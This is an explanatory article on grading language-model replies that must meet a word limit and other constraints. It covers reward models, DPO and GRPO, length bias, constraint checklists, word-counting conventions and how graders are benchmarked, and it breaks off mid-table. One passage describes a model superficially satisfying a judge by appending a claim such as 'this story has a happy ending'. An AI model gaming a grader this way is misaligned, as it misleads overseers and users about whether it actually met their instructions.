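# Grading responses that must meet a length limit and several other instructions

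## How responses are graded, and why a length limit causes trouble

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, and grading is deciding how good a reply is. Developers need grades during training, to determine which replies the model becomes more likely to give, and afterwards, to compare the finished model with others. For a sum or a piece of code, the grade can be a matter of fact, such as whether the answer is right or the program runs. Most requests, such as one to explain a rainbow, have no answer key, so developers rely on a grader. The grader may be a person, a scoring model, a general language model with instructions to judge, or, if the question is simple enough, an ordinary program.

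Requests often include constraints, which are conditions that a response either meets or violates, such as writing for a particular reader, avoiding jargon, or staying within a length limit like "at most 120 words". A length limit should be the easiest constraint to grade, since a computer can count words. But the usual graders don't count. They judge from a general impression of what a good response looks like, and length is part of that impression.

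### From comparisons to a score

Most grading of open-ended text begins with preference judgements, which are verdicts that one of two responses to the same request is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason for collecting them: people often find it easier to compare two things than to score one, and they do it more reliably.

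Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how annotators compare responses. An annotator sees two responses side by side and marks a position on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five points, with a tie in the middle, while an early one from the AI company Anthropic had eight, which doesn't allow a tie. Developers then mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep its direction, labeling one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that response to the other, so both may be wrong or both excellent. The label also doesn't show whether the annotator picked the response because it was accurate, friendly or long.

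A reward model learns from many such preference labels to give any response a single number, which can then serve as the training signal for another model. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to the end of an existing language model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and added a layer that converts its internal state at the last token of the response into one number.

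The link between numbers and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73% of the time. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the training step changes the scores much more, lowering A's and raising B's, so that repeated steps would eventually put B ahead. Over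 many pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the annotators' choices. This is logistic regression on differences in score.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 73%. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state more formally that comparisons identify the reward only up to a shift that depends on the request. No score, including 2.0, is therefore a pass mark. This matters for constraints because a reward model has no separate way to record that a response broke a rule. At best, the violation lowers the same score that accuracy, warmth and detail raise, so a response with enough detail can make up for the loss.

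### Judges that take instructions

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted in ordinary words to evaluate a response. Much of its appeal is that it needs no preference data of its own, since human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the prompts into four kinds, which ask the judge to give a score, answer a yes/no question, pick the better of two responses, or select from several options.

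Reward models and LLM judges are much the same kind of model, but they differ in practice in where their standard comes from. A reward model's standard is learned from preference data and stored in its weights, so nobody can amend it by adding a sentence. With an LLM judge, a developer can write the standard down, ask about one constraint at a time, and read the explanation that comes with the verdict. Generative reward models are a hybrid that writes a critique and then gives a score. An LLM judge still isn't neutral, because its own training included preference data or something like it, and it keeps whatever leanings it acquired there.

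Length causes trouble even when the judge's instructions mention it. Lambert reproduces a prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench that many later judges have followed. It lists depth and level of detail, both of which take words, among the qualities to consider, and then adds, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." This is a sensible precaution when the user has asked an open question. But when the user has asked for at most 120 words, the sentence, read literally, orders the judge to disregard one of the user's conditions. The same prompt also tells the judge to prefer the assistant that follows the user's instructions better, and it is not obvious which instruction should take priority.

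### What the grades are used for

The simplest use of a grader is best-of-N selection. A model writes N responses to one request, the grader scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the model, but it favors whatever the grader overvalues, and a larger N makes it more likely that one of the responses has a lot of it.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does change the model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy: the language model under training or evaluation, as opposed to the grader. DPO dispenses with a separate reward model. It takes pairs of chosen and rejected responses, keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference, and puts the following quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the score:

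$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for the reference, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely training keeps the policy to the reference. The loss falls as the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the chosen response increases relative to the same ratio for the rejected one. In practice the policy's probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further. The grader affects training only by determining, before training starts, which response in each pair is labeled "chosen".

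Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, uses the grader throughout training. The policy writes a group of responses to one request, the grader scores each, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the four responses receive +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and the policy writes a new group. Because of the division, scores of 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0 produce the same four numbers. If the responses were equally good and those small differences came only from a bonus for length, the longest would still receive +1.41. Some variants of GRPO leave the division out, partly because it exaggerates small differences.

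### Length bias and where it may come from

Length bias is a grader's tendency to favour longer responses beyond what their quality warrants. Preferring a complete answer to a fragment is not length bias, even though the complete answer will usually be longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) makes this distinction in a way that is easy to apply to school mathematics, where one can stretch or compress a solution without making it any less correct. Its goal is a grader whose score does not change with length when correctness stays the same, so that padding never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

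Part of the difficulty is that longer answers often do contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, call length a surface factor and split the quality that a judge perceives into two parts. "Desirability" covers matters such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and does not depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length, though repeating the same answer three times adds length without adding information. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar effect when answers are marked against a list of criteria. Among answers to a single question, the one that covers more of the criteria tends to be both longer and better, so length becomes a proxy for completeness. A reward model trained only on labels can easily learn this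 proxy, because length is easier to judge than content and often leads to the same verdict.

Annotators may also reward visible effort. Lambert says training on preferences lengthens responses because a longer answer can feel more thorough, helpful or even trustworthy to someone evaluating it quickly. Psychologists know a similar habit from judgements of art and scholarship. According to the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, people who find quality hard to assess treat effort as a sign of it. This is reasonable enough for paintings and books, where extra time tends to show, but much less so for a language model, which can write three more paragraphs in seconds. Annotators with many pairs to compare may well still judge responses this way.

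Requests also seldom mention length. Only three of the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, a widely used test set of general instructions, state a length limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a user who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff. A few sentences would answer this, and so would several pages. The right length depends on things the request leaves out, such as whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. Annotators must still choose between responses, so each comparison depends on an assumption about the proper length. If annotators tend to prefer the fuller response when the request gives no length, the reward model learns to score fuller responses as better.

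All of these explanations probably apply in any one dataset, but they call for different remedies. If length is only a proxy for content, a grader that checks the content directly may not need to consider length. If annotators favor longer responses just for being long, the problem is in the labels.

### Why "at most" is a different problem

When a request has no length limit, a grader biased toward longer responses does modest harm. It picks the wordier of two decent explanations, and the user reads more than necessary. When there is a limit, the same bias makes the grader favor responses that exceed it.

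Suppose a reward model in effect adds 0.01 to the score for every word. A 200-word response then scores 1.0 higher than a 100-word response that is otherwise equal, and by the calculation above the model predicts that annotators will prefer the longer one 73% of the time. If the request says "at most 150 words", the longer response breaks an explicit condition, so the shorter one should score higher. The model must therefore subtract more than 1.0 for the violation, but only when the request contains a limit and the response exceeds it. The model learned a steady increase per word from ordinary preference data, but enforcing the limit requires a sudden drop in score at whatever word count the request sets.

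The grader has had few chances to learn when a length limit should change its verdict. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* notes that, judging by the datasets developers have released, training data with length instructions appears to be scarce. Without such data, the labels can't distinguish a general preference for longer answers from one that holds only when people haven't asked for short ones. If an annotator preferred a 300-word response to a 100-word one, adding "in 200 words or less" to the request should reverse the label, even though the responses are the same.

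### An example with five constraints

This request is the test case from here on: "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, in at most 120 words, with one everyday example, without bullet points, and end with a question." It sets five constraints. The word limit and the ban on bullet points are verifiable constraints, meaning that a short program can check them exactly. The closing question also counts as verifiable, since a program can check it almost exactly. The other two are judged constraints, because a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether the explanation suits a ten-year-old and whether the example is an everyday one.

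Three responses come back.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 190 words | 112 words | 118 words |
| At most 120 words | no | yes | yes |
| Suits a ten-year-old | yes | yes | yes |
| One everyday example | yes | yes | yes |
| No bullet points | yes | yes | yes |
| Ends with a question | yes | no | yes |
| Writing | the richest | good | plainer |

Most people would enjoy Response A the most, and they would not notice its fault without counting the words, because 190 words is a normal length for an explanation. B's fault is an omission, which is also easy to miss. A and B each violate one constraint, so whether they deserve the same mark depends on how a grader combines the separate verdicts. C follows all the user's instructions but is not very lively. A general preference for shorter responses would not solve the problem, because it would rank B above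 C for saving six words that the user had allowed.

There is a case for A. If the user is a parent who meant "120 words" as a rough guide, they may welcome seventy extra words of a better explanation. But if the text has to fit on a card beside a museum exhibit, A is useless as it stands, while B needs only one more sentence. We can't tell from the request which situation this is, but it does state a limit. Which of the three responses should a grader prefer, and which is it likely to prefer?

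## Splitting a request into checks and combining the verdicts

A grader that goes by overall impression will probably choose Response A. If it checks the five constraints one at a time, it will choose C under most ways of combining the results, while the ranking of A and B depends on the method used. To grade this way, someone first writes the constraints as yes/no questions. A program, an LLM judge or a person then answers each question, and a formula turns the answers into a score or a preference. The request leaves many choices open at each step.

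### Writing the checklist

The list of questions is called a checklist or, in many papers, a rubric. *VerIF* (2025), a method for training models on constraint checks, uses an LLM to write it. The prompt requires one checker per constraint, allows only constraints stated in the request, and requires a scope for each. Its example is a 300-word limit, which might apply to the whole text or just one section. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a framework for generating constraints, also requires each constraint to be atomic, meaning that it can't be split into smaller ones.

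The phrase "with one everyday example" could mean at least one example or exactly one, and a response with two everyday examples passes only under the first reading. If a checklist repeats the user's phrase, the judge has to choose a reading and may choose differently for different responses. The checklist below specifies the reading. It also words every check so that "yes" means the response complied, including the check for the ban on bullet points, because a grader that adds up the yeses would otherwise reward responses that use them.

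| Question | Who answers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response have at most 120 words? | program | counts the words and compares |
| Would a ten-year-old follow it? | LLM judge, with a person checking a sample | reads the text |
| Does it give exactly one example from everyday life? | LLM judge | reads the text |
| Is it free of bullet points? | program | looks for lines that begin with a bullet mark |
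| Does it end with a question? | program | looks for a question mark at the end |

None of the five questions concerns the sky, so a hundred words on why ice melts, with one everyday example and a question at the end, would pass them all. The *VerIF* prompt forbids checkers for the task itself or for its quality, so a grader that uses such a checklist needs a separate judgement of the answer. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025), which has a model check and revise its own responses, adds one to stop the revisions from improving compliance at the expense of the user's actual task.

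Some checklists are impossible to satisfy because their constraints conflict. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds test requests by adding constraints one after another and discards any request whose constraints conflict, such as one that demands both an all-lowercase sentence and uppercase words. A grader handling real users' requests can't discard them, but it can flag the conflict before marking every response down.

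### Choosing who answers

Separating out the constraints that a program can check goes back to Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023). In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, they built the benchmark IFEval from "verifiable instructions" such as "write in more than 400 words", arguing that human verdicts are hard to reproduce and that an LLM judge might be biased or not good enough. *VerIF* uses a second prompt to sort the constraints automatically, sending word counts, paragraph counts and the presence of keywords to simple rules, and style, tone and other matters of meaning to an LLM.

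How many of the checks a program can do depends on the requests. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of whether models keep to constraints over a long conversation, had 234 firm constraints, and 104 of them (44.4%) contained a number that a program could test, such as a cap on a budget or a duration. On 2,981 checks, the program and an LLM judge agreed 96.3% of the time, but almost every check came out as "met". The program flagged a problem in 0.5% of cases and the judge in 3.9%, and two graders who flagged cases at random at those rates would agree about 95.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.16, because 96.3 is about a sixth of the way from 95.6 to 100.

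Part of the gap arises because the judge could mark a constraint as "stretched" as well as violated, and the study counted both as problems, whereas a program can only compare numbers. The program agreed just as weakly with human raters, with a kappa of 0.16 on a smaller set of 172 checks. So even for a numeric constraint, the program checks something narrower than what the user probably had in mind.

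Checking programs can also be wrong. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that one IFEval request required the character "#" at least four times, but its checker accepted only the letters a to z. In other cases the request contradicted its checker's settings. For *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, Ye, Zhang and colleagues had an LLM write the checking code and accepted each piece only after two graduate students in a row found no fault. This review takes extra work, but developers do it only once per check, whereas a judge can make a new mistake on every response.

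The judge's instructions matter a great deal for the constraints that remain. Sharma and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to answer "no" if a constraint is only partly satisfied, if the judge has to infer that it is satisfied, or if there is any doubt. This works for a constraint like "state that admission is free" but badly for "suits a ten-year-old", since a good explanation wouldn't include a statement that it suits a ten-year-old. The same researchers point out that a judge that looks for explicit evidence can also be too lenient. A model told to give a story a happy ending might simply append "this story has a happy ending", and the judge would accept it.

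Their remedy is to use an LLM to cut each article to a quarter of its length, then ask the same questions about the summary. On one set of news articles, GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of constraints in the full text and 48.4% in the summary. Superficial compliance surely accounts for a lot of the drop, but a summary also removes details that a user may have wanted, so the lower figure is not a measure of cheating. The method also wouldn't make sense for checking a word limit or a closing question.

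A judge can check the constraints together or separately. Sharma and colleagues put all 39 constraints for an article into one prompt, with firm instructions not to merge or skip any. Park runs a separate prompt for each type of constraint (format, numbers, length and content) to keep one verdict from interfering with another. Separate prompts cost more, but the expense is probably worth it for a request with five constraints.

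### What counts as a word

"At most 120 words" is the easiest item on the checklist to grade once everyone agrees on what a word is. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts every string of characters between spaces in the complete visible output. A contraction such as "isn't" or a hyphenated compound is one word. Headings count, as does a dash or a pair of hash signs that stands alone as formatting.

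*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* instead counts words with the tokenizer in NLTK, a Python library for processing language, and discards punctuation. NLTK leaves hyphenated words whole but splits "isn't" into "is" and "n't", so the contraction counts as two words. NLTK also rewrites straight double quotation marks as pairs of other characters, which the punctuation filter doesn't recognize, so each quotation mark counts as a word.

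Consider this passage under a limit of 20 words:

"Sunlight isn't one color. It's a mix, and air scatters the blue part more. That's why the sky's blue!"

| Counting rule | The passage alone | With the heading "## Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| Strings between spaces, everything included | 19 | 25 |
| NLTK words without punctuation, everything included | 23 | 28 |
| Strings between spaces, heading lines left out | 19 | 19 |

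The passage meets the limit under the first rule but exceeds it under the second, only because of its four contractions. The same could happen to Response C. If its 118 words were counted by splitting at spaces, three contractions would bring it to 121 under the NLTK rule, and an explanation for a ten-year-old is likely to contain at least three. None of the three responses would then satisfy the whole request.

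Other definitions of a word also change the count. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of conference papers, counts only strings that begin with a letter, so it excludes "1871". According to its appendix, such choices "change results quietly". Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a rule that splits at spaces would count a whole sentence as one word. *Logical AI OS* (2026) counts each Chinese character and each unbroken run of Latin letters or digits as one unit.

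A program also needs a convention for counting characters, because a computer can store an accented letter either as one character or as a letter followed by an accent. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares the cost of processing different languages, converts all text to one standard form before counting.

Computer code is also awkward to count. GNU's *What to Count?*, a chapter of a programming manual, counts ten words and symbols in a short function named "multiply-by-seven". A counter that splits names at hyphens and skips the multiplication sign would find eleven. If a user asks for "a 100-word explanation with a code example", it is more sensible to leave the code out of the count, but the checklist has to specify that.

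A length check also depends on which text it counts. The word-count rule in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) covers only the main body and skips title lines. *Logical AI OS* also excludes remarks to the user, such as an opening announcement, a closing pleasantry or a sentence in which the response gives its own length. When in doubt, it leaves text in the count. Counting the complete output is the simplest rule and is right when software passes the response on unedited. For text that a person will copy onto a museum card, it seems harsh to count an opening such as "Here's an explanation for a ten-year-old:" toward the limit.

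Developers often set length limits in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text, and convert them at a rate of 0.75 words per token. At that rate, a 120-word limit becomes a cap of 160 tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) calls this rule an oversimplification. On the 10,000 most frequent English words, the tokenizers for DeepSeek and Mistral models average closer to 0.6 words per token, while those for Claude and Gemini stay well above 0.75 for the first 5,000. On words drawn at random from a large dictionary, the rate falls to between 0.35 and 0.45. At 0.6 words per token, the 160-token cap would hold only 96 words. A token cap can stop a response from running on forever, but it is a poor substitute for counting words when the user set the limit in words.

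### "At most", "about" and "between"

The wording of a limit determines which counts pass. Sharma and colleagues' judge prompt treats "less than N words" as strict, so exactly 120 words fails "less than 120" but passes "at most 120". "About N words" allows 10 percent either way, so "about 120 words" allows 108 to 132, and both B and C pass. A range needs two comparisons, and the checklist should specify whether the end points count, as they do in Zhan and colleagues' range of 8 to 12 words.

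The 10 percent tolerance should not spread to "at most". It would raise the limit to 132 and hand the model twelve words that the user refused. If a developer wants to forgive small overruns, it is better to keep the strict verdict and record the size of the overrun beside it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of how models revise their text, reports its results in much this way, with one indicator for whether a response meets everything and a separate list of how far it misses each constraint. For an upper limit L, the relative overrun is

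$$v(y) = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{len}(y) - L)}{L}$$

which is 70/120, or about 0.58, for Response A and zero for the other two.

Grading by distance from a target is reasonable when a user asks for an exact length. The scale in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) gives 10 points for exactly 35 words, 8 or 9 for a miss of up to three words in either direction, and 3 or fewer for a miss of more than fifteen. Applying the same scale to "at most 120 words" would penalize B for being eight words short, even though B meets the limit.

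Models may respond differently to two wordings that mean the same thing. Zhan and colleagues asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models hit the number 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", but only 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". For every wording, annotators took the instruction to mean exactly N words in at least 90% of judgements. With another phrasing, "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the pairs of models with a clear order swapped places. The checklist item is the same in all these cases, so a compliance rate measured with one phrasing depends partly on that phrasing. The effect is smaller with wider limits, but it remains. Among six of the models, compliance with a range of 8 to 12 words fell from 89.4% to 80.6% when the instruction used "avoid".

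### Why a program should do the counting

LLM judges are bad at counting words, partly because they read tokens, which can be whole words or only pieces of words. In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), a benchmark where language models write text templates and grade one another's work, one criterion is whether a template has "impressive length". Five judges looked at the same fixed template, and the word counts they reported ranged from 79 to 120. Claude Opus 4.5 put it at about 120 words, comparable to the reference, and gave it 6 out of 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro put it at 79, noticeably shorter than the reference, and gave it 4. Under a 100-word limit, these two judges would have disagreed about whether the template complied.

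These judges had reasoning and tools switched off, and nobody had asked them for an exact count. A judge with more room to reason could count word by word, and one with tools could run a program. But a few lines of code can count directly and faster, and a developer who relies on the judge still has to trust that it used the right definition of a word. Many judge prompts still leave the counting to the model. Sharma and colleagues' prompt, for example, explains the comparison for each kind of limit but doesn't supply the count to compare.

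In early experiments, Park found LLMs inaccurate when the required number of characters was large, so an external tool counts the characters and the judge only checks whether the count falls within the stated range. Park leaves small counts, such as the number of listed items, to the model because writing a separate tool for every countable thing is inefficient.

A program can compare 112 with 120, but the judge is still needed because users state limits in free text. The judge has to read the request, find the number, and work out which part of the response it applies to. *ScopeIF* (2026) divides the work more finely. An LLM may generate the checking function, but to count words and sentences it must call fixed counters that human experts wrote, unless the constraint says otherwise. The LLM must also copy the relevant passage from the response word for word, so that the program measures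 what the policy wrote.

### Combining the verdicts

Once every question has an answer, let $c_i$ be 1 if the response meets constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise, where $k$ is the number of constraints. The table shows the three responses' scores under the usual rules. For contrast, the last row shows a judge that runs no checks and favors longer responses.

| Rule | Formula or procedure | A | B | C | A against B |
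|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction score | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i c_i$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | tie |
| All-or-nothing score | $\prod_i c_i$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | tie |
| Weighted sum (length 0.4, the others 0.15 each) | $\sum_i w_i c_i$ | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1 | B |
| Length gate, then quality | over the limit loses | loses | compared with C | compared with B | B |
| Pareto dominance | compares two checklists | below C | below C | above both | no verdict |
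| Length-favoring judge | overall impression | first | last | second | A |

The fraction score is the share of constraints met. It gives credit for partial progress, which makes it useful for finding out what a model gets wrong and for telling a near miss from a severe failure. But it depends on how the checklist's author divided the request. Splitting the example constraint into "has an example" and "the example is from everyday life" would raise the scores of A and B to 5/6 with no change in either response.

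Easy questions also inflate the score. Sharma and colleagues had a model write articles from the main task alone, without the constraints. Its articles still met more than half of the constraints that the researchers had generated from features shared by two similar articles.

The all-or-nothing score is the product of the verdicts, so one failed check makes it zero. It suits cases where a single violation makes the response useless, such as text that another program has to read in a fixed format. It also matches the request more closely than the other measures, because the user asked for all five constraints to be met. But it gives A the same zero as a response that breaks every rule. This is a handicap in training, because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group and so learns nothing when every response in the group scores zero.

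A weighted sum lets some constraints count for more than others. With the weights in the table, B beats A because the length limit has the largest weight. Swapping the weights of the length limit and the closing question would make A beat B by the same margin. Since the weights can decide which response wins, a weighted sum makes sense only when there is a basis for them, such as a user's stated priorities or the known consequences of each kind of failure.

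Developers often add a quality score to the sum, which brings back the problem with reward models. Suppose A, B and C score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for quality. If the total is half quality and half fraction score, A gets 0.85 and the others get 0.75 each, so A ranks first again despite being seventy words over the limit.

A length gate prevents that trade. It looks at length before anything else:

$$y_1 \succ y_2 \quad \text{if} \quad \text{len}(y_1) \le L < \text{len}(y_2)$$

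If both responses fit the length limit, a judge compares their quality. The rule must also cover the case where both are too long, unless one response is sure to fit, as the baseline in the benchmark AlpacaEval-LI always does. A gate is suitable when something external sets a hard limit, such as a text field or a printed card, and it is still unclear which of the responses that fit reads best.

However, a gate on length enforces only the length limit. It removes A, but a judge that then compares only the writing in B and C may well choose B, which is livelier but lacks the closing question. The developer could add the other program checks to the gate. If it also checks bullet points and the closing question, only C passes.

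Pareto dominance, a notion from economics, avoids weights altogether. Response $y_1$ dominates $y_2$ if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one:

$$c_i(y_1) \ge c_i(y_2) \ \text{for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad c_j(y_1) > c_j(y_2) \ \text{for some } j$$

C dominates A because it matches A on four constraints and also meets the limit, and it dominates B because of the question at the end. The rule doesn't rank A against B, since each meets a constraint that the other violates. Leaving such pairs unranked suits a developer who wants labels that nobody could reasonably dispute, and IF-RewardBench, a benchmark for graders, uses the rule. If a system must return one of two responses to a waiting user, its developer has to add another way to choose when the rule doesn't rank them.

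### Why more constraints mean lower all-or-nothing scores

Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability $q$, and that meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The chance of meeting two is $q \times q$, and each further constraint multiplies the chance by $q$ again, so for $k$ constraints

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = q^k$$

With $q = 0.9$ this gives 0.59 at five constraints and 0.35 at ten. At the 39 constraints in each of Sharma and colleagues' requests it is below 0.02. The fraction score averages 0.9 for any number of constraints, so the same model can score high or low depending on the rule. To satisfy all five constraints in nine responses out of ten, a model has to meet each one about 98% of the time, and for ten constraints about 99%.

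Constraints are rarely independent in practice. A model that meets each of five constraints 90% of the time could meet all five in as many as 90% of responses, if the same responses break every rule, or in as few as 50%, if each violation falls in a different response. Constraints that compete for the same resource lower that share. In the sky request, for instance, an everyday example uses up some of the limited words. ComplexIF, a benchmark for trained models, tests how well the formula holds.

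Measured scores do fall steeply as requests add constraints. Ye, Huang and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025 and earlier, and counted a response as correct only if it met every constraint. Average accuracy was 80.82% on requests with one type of constraint and 36.76% on requests with four types. Compounding explains only part of this drop, because the hardest requests always include a length constraint, and models had more trouble with length than with content. In *CCTU*, where a task involves seven types of constraint on average, none of the nine models tested completed more than 20% of tasks while obeying every constraint. By the formula, a model that always solved the task and met each of seven constraints with probability 0.8 would score 21%.

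If constraints are independent, we can also calculate how often Pareto dominance decides between two responses. Suppose each response meets each constraint with probability 0.9. With five constraints, one response dominates the other in about 51% of pairs, the two have identical results in 37%, and each is better on something in the remaining 12%. With ten constraints, one response still dominates in about half the pairs, but the share in which each is better on something rises to 36%. Longer checklists therefore produce fewer exact ties and more conflicts, which a developer needs weights or a person to resolve.

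The grader's mistakes compound too. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 3% of its checks, a response that meets every constraint will get full marks only 86% of the time with five checks and 74% with ten. A check that is always right doesn't lower that chance, which is a good reason to use programs for every constraint they can check.

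## Testing whether a grader notices violations

A grader's mistakes compound across a checklist, so a developer needs to know how often it makes them. The developer can have people label each constraint in a set of responses as met or violated, then compare the grader's verdicts with those labels. Simple accuracy is a poor summary, because most responses meet most of their constraints and a grader that approved everything would often be right.

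### Three measures on a small example

Suppose a model writes twenty responses to the sky request, which has five constraints, and people find 25 violations in the 100 checks. A judge reports 20 violations, of which 15 are real, so it has raised five false alarms and missed ten violations. It agrees with people on 85 of the 100 checks, while a judge that always answered "met" would agree on 75.

F1 on violations ignores the checks that both sides call "met". It combines precision, the share of reported violations that are real (15/20 = 0.75), with recall, the share of real violations that the judge reports (15/25 = 0.60):

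$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0 on violations, because it never finds one. On met constraints, the first judge's F1 is 0.90 and the always-"met" judge's is 0.86, so a high F1 on met constraints is weak evidence that a judge notices violations.

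For Cohen's kappa, let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two graders would reach by guessing at their own usual rates. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

Here $p_e$ is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65. Kappa is symmetric, so it can also compare two people or two judges when neither is the reference. In *ComplexIF* (2026), pairs of LLM judges agreed on 94% to 96% of items, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64 because about 90% of the items that reached a judge passed.

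Kendall's tau measures whether a judge puts responses in the same order as people do. It takes every pair of responses and counts those that both sides order the same way ($C$) and those that they order in opposite ways ($D$). The version that allows for ties is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{n_{\text{people}} \times n_{\text{judge}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{people}}$ and $n_{\text{judge}}$ are the numbers of pairs that each side puts in order at all. People would place Response C above both A and B and leave A and B level. A judge that favors length and ranks them A, C, B is right about C and B but wrong about A and C, so its tau is 0. A judge that works through the checklist but overlooks B's missing question gives B and C full marks. It is right about C and A, ties C with B, and puts B above A where people saw no difference, for a tau of 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. Identical orders give 1 and reversed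 orders give −1. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the judge has 80% of the pairs the right way round.

### How people labelled IF-RewardBench

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, is the broadest test of this kind. It contains 842 instructions, selected for quality, variety and clarity from about 24,600. Those came from existing benchmarks, real use, and an LLM that added constraints to simpler requests. Of the 842, 393 are single messages, 202 are conversations in which earlier constraints may still apply, and 247 come with a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). An LLM split most of the instructions into checklists, which people then corrected. The average instruction has about 5.4 constraints.

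For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote all eight responses, so that they would differ more in compliance than in style. If an instruction came with a checking program, the researchers used it to check the responses. For the rest, they hired 22 people who held or were studying for a degree. Two of them judged each response separately, and a third person reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the remaining responses.

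The preference pairs come from Pareto dominance. Two reviewers then checked each pair and dropped it if both responses broke the same constraint and the one labeled worse broke it less badly, or if the responses differed greatly in something else, such as writing quality. They kept about 71% of the pairs, leaving 6,011 responses and 9,145 pairs. The preferred response is the longer one in 49% of these pairs, so favoring length doesn't help a grader.

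This filtering makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the case that matters most for length limits, where the better-written response breaks the limit. Response A breaks the limit and is the best written of the three, so the reviewers would probably have discarded the pair of A and C. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether a grader notices a violation when the violating response isn't also better written. A grader with a length bias could do worse on real requests than its score here suggests.

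People don't agree perfectly about violations either. In the first round, the two labellers gave the same verdict 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. In the later review, agreement with the final labels was 95%, with a kappa of 0.87, which the researchers call almost perfect. But the reviewers could see the earlier verdicts and the written reasons, so 0.67 is the better estimate of how well two careful people agree when working independently.

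The researchers also had a new group of people repeat the labelling, to find out what score a grader could reasonably reach. This group had an F1 of 0.923 on met constraints and 0.744 on violations. A grader would score 0.744 if it missed about a quarter of the violations and about a quarter of the violations it reported were not real. The group used the full procedure with two labellers and an inspector, so a single annotator in a hurry would presumably do worse.

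### How the graders did

Wen and colleagues tested 22 graders on two tasks. In the first, the grader receives the checklist and judges every constraint in one pass, and the fraction score then ranks the responses. In the second, the grader sees the request and two responses, without a checklist, and picks the one that follows the instructions better. Comparing every pair this way and converting the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess, produces a ranking. Reward models can only do the second task, which they do by scoring each response.

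| Grader | F1 on violations | Tau with checklist | Tau on whole responses | Tau with checklist, single messages | Tau on whole responses, single messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 | not tested | 0.789 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | not tested | 0.639 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
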